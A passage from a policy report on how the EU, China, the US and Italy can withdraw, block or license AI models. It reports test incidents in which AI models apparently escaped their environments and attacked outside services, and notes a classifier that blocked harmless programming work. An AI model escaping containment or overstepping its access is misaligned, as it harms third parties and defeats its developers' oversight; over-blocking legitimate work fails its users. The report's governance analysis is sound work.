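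A company that sells little in Europe, however, might find leaving cheaper than paying the maximum fine. If only 2 per cent of Tarn's revenue came from the EU, that fine would exceed a year of its European sales.

### The product law behind these powers

The EU had powers to withdraw and recall products long before it had rules for AI. Regulation 2019/1020 governs how national authorities police toys, machinery, electrical goods and many other products. If an authority finds a dangerous heater on sale, it tells the company to correct the problem. If the company does not, the authority must ensure the heater is withdrawn from sale or recalled from customers.

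Article 94 of the AI Act gives AI developers the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's market surveillance regulation (Regulation 2019/1020). Under Article 18, an authority must state the exact grounds for its decision and normally give the company at least ten working days to respond before it acts. In an emergency, it can act first and hear the company afterwards. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* page links the article to a passage in the Act's preamble that describes these rights as a safeguard.

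National authorities can stop a physical product, such as a heater, at the border or remove it from shops. The Commission has no comparable way to remove a model that runs on servers in Virginia, so it depends on the developer to cut off European customers. National regulators can also act under other laws, as Italy's data protection authority has done against chatbots.

The AI Act does require checks before sale for "high-risk" AI systems. A system is a finished product, such as software that ranks job applicants, and it may be built on a general-purpose model. Its provider must complete a conformity assessment, which establishes that the system meets requirements for things like data quality and human oversight. In many cases the provider does the assessment itself, but an independent body must assess some systems. Tarn could therefore sell Heron without an assessment, but a company that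 built Heron into a medical device might need one.

Those duties have not started yet. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the EU adopted in July 2026, postponed them to December 2027 for systems in listed uses such as recruitment and to August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules. Brussels Signal (2026) reported the new dates in May. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and to member states' slowness in setting up the bodies that would carry out the assessments. The Omnibus left the August 2026 date for general-purpose models unchanged.

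### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission faced its first difficult case before its powers took effect. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations. By 31 July the Commission was in talks with both companies, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

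The first known formal requests came within about five weeks of the powers taking effect. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reported in early September that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, had confirmed that selected developers were sent questions about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. She did not name the developers. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacks.

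Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which summarises the Euronews report. Virkkunen told the scientific panel on 9 October that the first requests covered three topics. One was security, including whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot escape.

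The Commission had still not opened formal proceedings in early December. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing to open them that month or in January (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission needs formal proceedings to impose a fine, but not to evaluate a model or request its withdrawal.

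In May, OpenAI's models left another test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file the incident report the Act requires. A missing report is much easier to prove than inadequate risk management. But the Commission could not yet fine anyone in May, so OpenAI could object to a penalty for something it failed to do before the Commission had that power.

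### The research exemption

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the escapes. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the developer puts it on the market. On a plain reading, this exclusion covers a security test inside a laboratory. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), says that the Act regulates only models on the EU market, not research or prototypes. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation" and that using its powers on unreleased models raises complex questions of interpretation.

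The Commission relies on Article 55, which requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may stem from the models' *development*. The Commission told Soares that these duties run from the start of the large pre-training run until the model's retirement. It was more cautious in its earlier questions and answers, where it acknowledged the exemption, said that certain duties nevertheless apply during the development of models intended for the market, and promised further clarification.

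The two articles can be reconciled if the duty depends on what the developer plans to do with the model. A company that intends to sell a model in the EU would have to manage the risks of testing it, while a university that builds one purely for research would not. Under this reading, the word "development" in Article 55 would still have an effect, but the exemption would cover less than its wording suggests.

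The Commission may not need to win that argument for every model. The exemption protects testing only before a model reaches the market. The Next Web reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI planned to launch publicly on 9 July, was among the models that broke into Hugging Face. If OpenAI was already selling Sol in Europe when the test took place, it would struggle to call the test pre-release research. The Commission also says in its answers that different stages of a model's development do not count as different models, which might help it argue that the exemption does not cover an experimental version of a model already on sale.

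Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, argues that the Act can apply once a developer starts using a system inside the company, or once staff in the EU use its output. On that view, the exemption covers work done before internal use, but not the use itself. The argument is plausible for a company whose engineers in Dublin work with an unreleased model every day, but weaker for a model that runs only in an American test environment.

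Even if the Act applies, withdrawal would be an odd remedy for an escape during a test, because the developer may not have put the model on the market. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company could also say it had shut down the model involved and moved on to another. Pandit suggested that regulators might restrict models' internet access until the developer had fixed the safety problems. A binding commitment to isolate future tests could achieve this, and a fine could punish the earlier failure.

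### Staff and political room

About 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety in June 2026, according to Agence Europe. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited by Christoph, recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models alone by 2030. The Office can hire outside experts, but few people can test a frontier model properly. The Commission must also consider any contracts these experts have had with developers in the previous 12 months, which could rule out some of the most experienced.

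The Commission plans to use its formal powers sparingly. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls informal compliance talks its "first tool of choice" and says that in one important way nothing would change in August. This is sensible with so few staff, since a company that cooperates can explain its safeguards faster than officials can work them out. But it also makes the Office dependent on companies' willingness to cooperate, and a developer that sees little chance of a penalty has less reason to do so.

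The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms, gives some idea of how quickly the Commission might act. Christoph notes that the Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the law's main duties taking effect, and later against TikTok, Meta and others, but none of those cases led to a fine in the first year. The team handling those cases was larger than the AI Office's and had years of experience in competition cases. The AI Office enforces its rules centrally, which gives it one advantage over Europe's data protection regulators, who divide the work among 27 countries.

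The companies concerned are mostly American. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) predicted that the new powers would worsen already tense relations between these companies and the Commission. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the Office has the powers it needs but lacks the political backing, money and expertise to use them immediately. When Amodei proposed in September to slow down AI development, a Commission spokesperson replied that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce its safeguards.

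Withdrawing a leading model would also hurt European businesses that relied on it, and the Commission would have to explain to them why customers elsewhere could keep using it. For these reasons, the first cases seem more likely to end in binding commitments or fines than in a withdrawal. The threat of withdrawal can still improve the Commission's bargaining position if developers think the Commission would act in a serious case.

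### Companies that stay away

A developer can avoid most of this by not selling in the EU. In June 2024 Apple said it would hold back its Apple Intelligence features there, and they reached European iPhones only the following spring. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its upcoming multimodal Llama model, which could process images as well as text, in the EU. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large platforms, while Meta cited an unpredictable regulatory environment after a dispute over training AI on Europeans' posts. Neither company's main complaint was about the AI Act, so it is hard to say how many delays the Act's new powers will add.

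Meta's case also shows that a company can do little to keep an open-weight model out of one region. When Meta published the model's weights that September, the licence denied rights to people and companies based in the EU. Such a licence can discourage a bank or a car maker from using the model, but it does not stop anyone from obtaining a copy.

These delays mostly harm Europeans, and the harm is as hard to see as the harm from leaving a useful medicine unapproved. Critics of the Act can fairly count such losses against it, even if the Commission never orders a withdrawal. But a company's stated reason for a delay is weak evidence that the Act caused it, because the company may also be short of computing power or hoping to pressure legislators. And if a developer stays away because it cannot show that its model is reasonably safe, the Act is working as intended.

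A developer can also keep a model out of the Commission's reach by not offering it in the EU. Anthropic restricted Mythos worldwide in April, and by May the Commission had met with the company several times without getting access to the model. A spokesperson told Brussels Signal that the Commission would ensure access "if needed" once its powers began in August. By June, Anthropic had offered access to the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to Agence Europe. The Commission may have been too confident, since the Act defines a provider as someone who puts a model on the market. A developer that did not offer a model to anyone in the EU could argue that Article 92 gave the Commission no right to inspect it, even though hackers elsewhere might use the model against European companies.

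## China's filing rules and national bans on foreign software

Unlike the European Union, China makes companies wait for official clearance before they offer a chatbot to the public. The central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect on 15 August 2023, cover anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China, including through an API. If a service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", its provider must carry out a security assessment and file details of the algorithm with the government. In practice, this requirement applies to all the usual chatbots and image generators, according to *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy.

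Research and internal use are exempt as long as the company offers nothing to the public. Tarn could train Heron in Shanghai and let its own engineers use it without filing anything. The Measures also do not mention publishing a model's weights.

### From registration to clearance

The Measures refer to older rules on recommendation algorithms, under which a company files within ten working days of starting its service. They do not require the company to wait for approval. *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026) argues that regulators turned this light registration into a licence by withholding approval until they were satisfied with a model's safety and its agreement with "core socialist values".

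Scholars have disagreed about whether that is right, and ChinaTalk contrasted two leading experts who had reached nearly opposite conclusions. One of them, Angela Huyue Zhang, reported that lawyers had seen many companies only have to register their assessments with local offices. ChinaTalk's own research supported the stricter interpretation, finding that registering an ordinary algorithm was largely a formality but that the authorities tested large generative models directly, over several rounds. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026), which compares China with the UK, also describes repeated consultation and testing, and notes that this process has no explicit basis in law.

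China therefore has something close to approval regulation, but no statute sets out the grounds for refusal. A company whose application stalls would struggle to show that officials had broken a rule.

Providers must file their algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, and their generative AI service with the CAC's provincial office, according to Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) in *Cybersecurity 2026*. The provincial office deals with the company during the rounds of testing. According to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape*, a company must finish developing its model before submitting it, and the review then takes two to five months. In February 2026, Beijing officials said that one-to-one guidance had cut the average there to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Two months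 is still twice as long as the longest review in the American voluntary framework.

The provincial offices may not be entirely neutral, because a local government that competes for AI companies has a reason to help them get their models cleared. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026) advertised the city's national lead in cleared models.

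Cui (2025), in *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges*, reports that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had registered 64 generative AI services by December 2023 and 302 a year later. The latest count, in the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), is 1,245 services by 31 October 2026, including 133 from September and October. Another 955 applications had gone through a simpler local registration, open to products that call a model someone else has already filed.

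These numbers are evidence that compulsory clearance doesn't have to stifle an AI industry, since Chinese developers have kept releasing competitive models throughout. But the CAC counts only services that complete the process, so the figures don't show how many applications officials rejected, how many companies gave up, or what successful applicants removed from their models to pass.

### What the tests measure

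*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, gives the most detailed public account of the assessment and lists 31 risks. Eight concern politics and public order, such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, promoting terrorism or spreading false information. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, and seven are harms to individuals, such as defamation. The last two are inaccurate answers and useless answers in sensitive services such as medical advice.

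The company, or an outside assessor that it hires, then runs a series of checks:

1. It examines at least 4,000 items of training data by hand, and at least 96 per cent must be acceptable. An automated check of at least a tenth of the data must reach 98 per cent.
2. It writes at least 2,000 test questions that cover all 31 risks, and updates them monthly. It puts at least 1,000 of them to the model and has people judge the answers, then repeats the exercise with a keyword search and with a classifier. At least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable each time.
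3. It asks at least 300 questions that the model should refuse. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of them.
4. It asks at least 300 questions that the model should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, its history, and people's age and health. The model may refuse no more than 5 per cent.

The fourth check stops a developer from passing by making its chatbot refuse anything sensitive. A test for dangerous abilities could include a similar check. Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 interrupted harmless programming work more often, and a regulator that measured only blocked attacks would have rewarded Anthropic for making the classifier even stricter.

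The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China followed with a national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. It keeps the 31 risks and the 90 per cent pass rate for answers. Several companies that must meet the standard helped draft it, including Baidu, DeepSeek and the cloud businesses of Alibaba and Huawei.

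Most of this tests what a chatbot says. The 31 risks do not include the ability to find software flaws, help make a biological weapon or escape a developer's control. Under the 2024 document, companies should watch for AI that can deceive people, copy itself or write malware, but it sets no test for any of these. CSET's *Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025), a summary by the Georgetown research centre that translated the standards, concludes that they reflect the leadership's worry about content the Communist Party finds objectionable. It also casts doubt on how closely companies follow them in the rush to release new models.

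Suppose Tarn submits Heron. Tarn could include questions about attacking water plants under "national security", but it doesn't have to. Even if it does, a model can give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass. That allowance makes sense for insults or factual errors, where harm grows roughly with the number of bad answers, but it makes little sense for instructions to shut down a water plant, because an attacker needs only one. Heron could pass the published standard easily, though the authorities' own tests may go further.

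China already has a working clearance system, with offices in every province and companies that are used to submitting their models. It could add a cyber test much faster than the United States could build the whole system. Loesel sees China's system as a warning, because an official who can hold up a model until it has safeguards against cyberattacks can later hold it up until it stops contradicting government policy. China's list of risks gives that worry some support, since it puts subversion and terrorism under one heading.

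The regulator also acts after launch. Providers must explain their training data and algorithms to inspectors on request, and officials can order a company to suspend a service if the company refuses to correct a violation, or in serious cases. Live products must display the name and filing number of the model they use, which makes unfiled ones easier to spot. The CAC took action against more than 14,000 products that broke the rules in the first phase of a 2026 campaign against abuses of AI, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026).

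### Foreign models in China

The CAC can tell other agencies to take "technical measures" against a foreign service that breaks Chinese rules. China has long been able to block such services with its national filtering system, often called the Great Firewall. The 2024 TC260 document also requires a Chinese company that builds its service on another company's foundation model to use one filed with the authorities, so a bank in Shanghai could not offer the public a chatbot that ran on an unfiled American model.

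The filing rules are only part of the reason the leading American models are unavailable in China. OpenAI cut off API access from the country in 2024, and Anthropic does not offer its models there either. Even if the CAC approved these models, Chinese customers would probably still not have access to them.

Foreign companies can enter the Chinese market by building their products on a Chinese model. AppInChina, a firm that helps foreign developers sell in China, recommends in *The Complete Guide to China’s AIGC Registration* that they use a model that has already been filed and register the finished application locally. A few foreign brands appear to have completed the full filing process. AppInChina's *What is China’s AIGC Filing?* lists Apple Intelligence as a filed service, for functions that run on the device.

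### The US supply-chain rules and Kaspersky

The United States has no general clearance system like China's, but it can ban software because of where it comes from. This power dates from an executive order that Trump issued in 2019 under a law on economic emergencies. The order lets the Commerce Department prohibit a transaction in information and communications technology if the supplier is under the ownership, control or jurisdiction of a "foreign adversary" such as China or Russia, and the department judges that the transaction poses an undue or unacceptable risk. When the department wrote the detailed rules in 2021, it listed AI among the technologies they covered. BIS runs these rules as well as export controls.

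The department issued its first ban under the rules on 20 June 2024, against the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky. It reasoned that the Russian government could force Kaspersky to hand over customers' data or to send them malicious code in an update. Either would be serious because antivirus software has unusually deep access to the computer it protects. The department did not need to show that Kaspersky had done either. The company complained that the decision was based on geopolitics and theoretical concerns instead of an evaluation of its products. It had offered to let an independent party verify them, but the department did not think this would remove the risk.

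Kaspersky had to stop selling to new American customers on 20 July and stop updating existing customers' software on 29 September. Sellers who disobeyed could be fined or prosecuted, but customers could keep using the software at their own risk. Kaspersky closed its American business and moved about a million customers to another product, UltraAV, which appeared on many computers without the owners choosing it. Google then removed Kaspersky's apps from its store in other countries too.

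This ban held fairly well, partly because installed antivirus software quickly loses its value without updates to recognise new viruses. A downloaded AI model keeps working without updates.

### TikTok

In 2020 Trump tried to use the same emergency law to ban TikTok, a video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. Federal judges blocked him, partly because that law protects the exchange of informational materials. Congress therefore passed a separate law, the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act, which President Biden signed in April 2024. It names TikTok and gave ByteDance until 19 January 2025 to sell the app's American business. According to a summary by the law firm Dorsey, no company in the United States could distribute, maintain or update TikTok after that date unless the business was free of Chinese control.

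The Act put pressure on Apple, Google and the companies that hosted TikTok's data, because American courts could easily enforce the law against them. The maximum penalty was $5,000 per user, or $850 billion for 170 million American users.

The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), two days before the deadline, by a vote of 9–0 according to SCOTUSblog's *TikTok, Inc. v. Garland*. TikTok and some of its users had argued that the ban violated their First Amendment right to free speech. The government had defended the law on two grounds, that China could collect Americans' data and that it could secretly influence what they saw. The Court relied on the first, holding that forcing a sale to keep sensitive data from a foreign adversary was not a disguised preference for some content over other content (quoted in Carolina Journal's *Supreme Court upholds federal TikTok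 ban taking effect Sunday*). The Court accepted the possibility of future harm as sufficient, although the government had conceded in the lower court that it had no specific intelligence showing that China had manipulated what Americans saw on TikTok.

TikTok shut down on the evening of 18 January and came back the next day, after Trump promised not to enforce the law. On 20 January, his first day in office, he ordered the Justice Department to delay enforcement for 75 days, and he later extended the delay four times. The Act allowed only one extension, of 90 days, and only if the President certified that a sale was well under way. Apple and Google kept the app out of their stores until 13 February, after the Attorney General had assured them that they would not face penalties.

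The dispute ended in January 2026, about a year after the Act's deadline, when a new joint venture took over TikTok's American operations. Oracle and the investment firms Silver Lake and MGX each hold 15 per cent. ByteDance kept 19.9 per cent, just under the 20 per cent at which the Act treats a company as foreign-controlled. The venture retrains TikTok's recommendation algorithm on American data under a licence from ByteDance. Critics questioned whether this complied with the Act's ban on cooperation over the algorithm, but the Act lets the President decide whether a sale qualifies, and Trump had decided that this one did.

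The law kept TikTok offline for less than a day, but the threat of a ban eventually led ByteDance to give up control of a business it had spent years refusing to sell. In the week before the deadline, hundreds of thousands of Americans joined Xiaohongshu as a substitute, though it was also a Chinese app and stored their data in China.

Apart from TikTok and ByteDance's other products, the TikTok statute covers only apps on which users can see content from other users. It would probably not cover a foreign chatbot from another company that shows people only their own conversations. The supply-chain rules are not limited to apps that show users each other's content.

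### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, blocked ChatGPT under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. On 30 March 2023, ten days after a fault exposed some users' payment details and conversation titles, the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no clear legal basis for training on it, and did not check users' ages. The order had the effect of a ban, though it did not mention one, because a chatbot cannot answer a question without processing it. A company that ignores such an order risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

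OpenAI blocked Italian users within a day or so. In April the Garante published its conditions for ChatGPT's return, and the service was available again on 28 April. OpenAI had added clearer notices, a form for people to object to the use of their data in training, and a question about users' age. The Garante had not asked it to change what the model could do. The Garante closed its investigation in December 2024 with a €15 million fine, which OpenAI called disproportionate and said it would appeal.

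The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied the effects of Italy's ChatGPT ban by tracking more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries on the code-sharing site GitHub. The Italians' output fell by about half on the first two working days of the ban and then recovered. Over the same period, Italians made more use of tools for getting round internet blocks. The ban seems to have disrupted the work of people who relied on ChatGPT for a few days, after which many of them regained access. It still pressured OpenAI into making the changes the Garante wanted, because the company wanted to do business openly in Italy.

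On 28 January 2025, days after DeepSeek's chatbot became a worldwide success, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked the Chinese company what personal data it collected and where it stored them. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, but people who had installed it could still use it.

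Unlike OpenAI, DeepSeek did not reach a quick settlement. In June 2025 Italy's competition authority opened a separate case over whether DeepSeek warned users clearly enough that its answers might be false, which suggests that Italian consumers could still use the service. DeepSeek had also published its weights, so other companies could offer the same model without sending any data to China. The Garante did not object to this, because it was protecting personal data and did not claim that the model was dangerous.

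### How often governments have acted

Few governments have used powers like these on AI. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, graded 24 countries on their ability to control how companies deploy AI. To reach either of the top two grades, a country needed a record of suspending, withdrawing or restricting a system since January 2024. About a fifth, or roughly five countries, reached those grades. More countries may have such a record, because a country that had one could still get a lower grade if it lacked other arrangements. By comparison, about two-thirds had stable arrangements for setting technical standards.

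Authorities in at least five of the 24 countries took such steps during the period the report covers:

- Italy's Garante issued its order against DeepSeek in January 2025.
- South Korea's privacy regulator persuaded DeepSeek to suspend new downloads in February 2025, and the app returned to stores in April after the company changed its privacy policy.
- Indonesia's communications ministry blocked Grok, the chatbot made by xAI, in January 2026 because people were using it to make fake sexual images. It restored access about three weeks later, under supervision.
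- The US Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026.
- China's CAC acted against thousands of products in its 2026 campaign.

Of the actions against a single named service, only the American one concerned a model's dangerous abilities. Indonesian officials imposed their block in response to real harm, but they could see the images themselves and did not need to evaluate the model.

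An authority can act quickly when it does not have to prove that a product is dangerous. Italy's Garante took ten days to act against ChatGPT and two to act against DeepSeek, because it only had to compare a company's data practices with the law. The American bans took years of investigation and politics, but they depended on equally simple facts, such as who owns a company, which a government can find out without testing the company's software.

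For the same reason, these laws are poorly suited to a model like Heron. The Commerce Department could ban Heron without running it if Tarn were Chinese, just as it could ban a harmless Chinese translation tool. If Tarn were American and had a careful privacy policy, neither the supply-chain rules nor the GDPR would give anyone a good reason to block Heron, even if a novice could easily use it to shut down a water plant.

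## Limits in US law on blocking a model

If the US government blocked Heron, Tarn could challenge the decision in court. The judge would ask whether Congress had authorised the block, whether it restricted speech that the First Amendment protects, and whether officials had followed a fair procedure and acted for a legitimate reason. A state that tried to keep Heron out would also have to show that it was not intruding on federal law or interstate trade.

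### Whether Congress has granted the power

A federal agency has only the powers Congress gives it. No federal statute mentions keeping a dangerous AI model off the market, so officials have to rely on laws written for other purposes. Courts have become less willing to let them. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court set out in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency that claims a power of great economic and political importance must point to clear authorisation from Congress. Mark and Scher therefore conclude that a licensing system for models would need a new law.

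The June order against Anthropic probably relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, but it is doubtful that using a model remotely counts as an export. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the order an unprecedented application of export law because it targeted the mere use of a model. A challenger could argue that Congress would have said so clearly if it had meant to let one department decide who may use a general-purpose product.

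The government's best reply is that Congress wrote the export law broadly to cover new technologies, and that courts usually give the President more freedom on national security. That reply became weaker in February 2026, when the Supreme Court held that a law on economic emergencies did not let the President impose tariffs. Three of the six justices in the majority applied the major questions doctrine even though the case involved foreign affairs. The other three thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. But the emergency law never mentions tariffs, while the export law is at least about keeping dangerous technology from foreigners. A court would probably be more sympathetic to an order that cut off users in Moscow than one that cut off a Canadian engineer in Seattle.

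Export law also does not cover Americans who use a model in the United States. If Tarn could check its customers' citizenship, the Commerce Department would need another law to keep Heron from an American customer in Ohio, however dangerous the model was.

A company might struggle to get a court to hear even a good argument against an export control. Companies usually challenge federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which lets a judge cancel a decision that is poorly reasoned or contradicts the evidence, but Congress exempted export controls from that kind of review. Anthropic therefore could not have asked a court to overturn the order merely because the jailbreak was trivial. It would have had to argue that the order was unconstitutional or that the department had acted entirely outside its powers.

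Claims that an agency exceeded its powers rarely succeed unless they can be brought under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). In 2022 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled against Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company that argued the Commerce Department had no authority to blacklist it over forced labour. In *NRC v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court compared such claims to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football.

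The exemption makes sense because export decisions can depend on secret intelligence, and because a shipment that leaves during a lawsuit can't be recalled. The second reason is weaker for a model on the developer's servers, since the developer can cut off access as soon as the government wins. A court might still worry about what an attacker could do with the model before then.

### Whether code, weights and outputs are speech

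The best-known case on software and free speech, *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, was also about export controls. In the early 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department told him he needed a licence to publish it, because its rules treated encryption software as a weapon. Bernstein sued in 1995. By the time the case reached the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, the Commerce Department had taken over the rules.

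In May 1999 two of the three judges on the panel sided with Bernstein and found the rules unconstitutional. They reasoned that cryptographers use source code, the form of a program that people can read, to explain ideas to each other. They also objected that the rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline for a final decision and did not let applicants go to court.

The Ninth Circuit withdrew that ruling a few months later so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, and the case ended without a binding decision. Other appeals courts have since agreed that source code can be speech but have allowed the government to regulate what a program does. In 2001, for example, one upheld an order against posting a program that broke the copy protection on DVDs. Mark and Scher list similar government victories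 in cases about nuclear simulation software and designs for homemade guns.

Bernstein's lawyers attacked the licence requirement as a prior restraint, a government act that forbids speech before it is published. American courts are more hostile to prior restraints than to punishment after publication. In 1971, the Supreme Court refused to let the Nixon administration stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The usual test since then has been whether publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. In 1979, a federal judge did stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after another paper published similar information.

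Mark and Scher think this strict test would apply to a ban on publishing AI research. They expect courts to treat a licensing system for models more leniently, as long as it has procedural safeguards. They doubt that the First Amendment protects weights at all, because nobody reads or discusses a model's parameters one by one. The weights instruct a machine, much as a compiled program does, and *Bernstein* protected only source code. They think training algorithms are more likely to be protected, because engineers write them in readable code and discuss them with each other.

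One weakness of the argument about weights is that nobody reads the individual bits of a video file either, yet a court would not let the government license films on that ground. A better distinction is that a film-maker has chosen what the film will show, while a set of weights has no particular message until somebody asks the model a question. Developers would answer that they deliberately shape a model's character and opinions, and that researchers publish weights so that others can study them.

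Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections. In practice this is close to the position of Mark and Scher, who also advise legislators to assume a high level of protection. This seems wise, because courts could strike down a whole licensing system that lacks safeguards if they decide that weights are speech, while safeguards that prove unnecessary would delay the government somewhat.

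The argument for protecting a model's outputs is stronger. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat them as the speech of the person using the model, and the public also has a right to receive information. In 1965 the Supreme Court applied that right to foreign communist propaganda sent by mail. But the question is still unsettled. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to hold, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, that a chatbot's output was speech.

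If a model's outputs are speech, the legal test depends largely on why the government blocked the model. A rule that targets particular ideas or subjects must pass strict scrutiny, which means it must be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. A content-neutral rule faces an easier test, as the TikTok law did. An evaluation in which Heron attacks a simulated water plant measures what the model can do, so the government could plausibly call it neutral. The government would find that harder to argue for a biology test that grades written answers.

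Mark and Scher believe that a ban on help with biological weapons could pass even strict scrutiny. They rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid Americans to teach peaceful dispute resolution to designated terrorist groups. The government did not have to prove that the groups were about to attack the United States. They are less sure that a court would accept loss of control as a reason, because the danger might seem too abstract. A test like China's, which marks a model down for politically subversive answers, would almost certainly fail.

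Critics could still object that a narrow safety test affects speech on other subjects. Researchers have found that training a model to write insecure code can make it produce malicious answers in unrelated conversations. Training a model to pass a cyber test might similarly change its answers about politics, even if nobody intended that.

### A licensing scheme built to satisfy *Freedman*

In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) the Supreme Court overturned a cinema owner's conviction because Maryland's board of censors could ban a film and leave the exhibitor to fight a slow case in court. Ronald Freedman had shown a film in Baltimore in 1962 without first submitting it to the board, which the state admitted would have approved it. The Court required the censor to go to court and prove its case, limited any ban before a judge's decision to a short, fixed period, and required that decision to be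 prompt. Later rulings also required officials to have clear standards for refusing a licence.

A licensing scheme that met all these requirements might work as follows for Heron:

1. The statute would define a failing result, such as enabling a novice to carry out a specified kind of attack. Officials could not refuse a licence just because they thought a release was against the national interest.
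2. The agency would have a fixed time to decide, perhaps 30 days from a complete application. If it missed the deadline, Tarn could release Heron.
3. To refuse the licence, the agency would have to go to court within days and prove that Heron had failed. It could present classified evidence in a closed session.
4. The judge would have to decide quickly, and any temporary block would end if the agency lost.

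The deadline would bring AI licensing closer to the 1938 rule for medicines, which allowed a drug to be sold if the regulator did not object in time, than to the 1962 rule. A scheme that let an agency block a model indefinitely by doing nothing would have the same defect as Maryland's, though supporters of strict licensing may find a deadline too permissive.

Anthropic's option under which the agency must ask a court for each remedy fits *Freedman* well. The FRONTIER Act sets firm deadlines, but a developer would have to sue to overturn a final emergency order, which would usually stay in force during the case. A court might reject that arrangement if it applied *Freedman* in full, or it might decide that *Freedman* does not apply. The Supreme Court has relaxed the requirements for some business licences, and in 2002 it held that a permit system for events in Chicago's parks did not have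 to meet them, because the system did not depend on what people wanted to say.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Anthropic has won in one court and lost in another in its dispute with the Pentagon. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that banned its use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company to allow "all lawful uses" by 27 February. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

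Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two procurement laws. Challenges under the two laws go to different courts, so Anthropic had to bring two cases.

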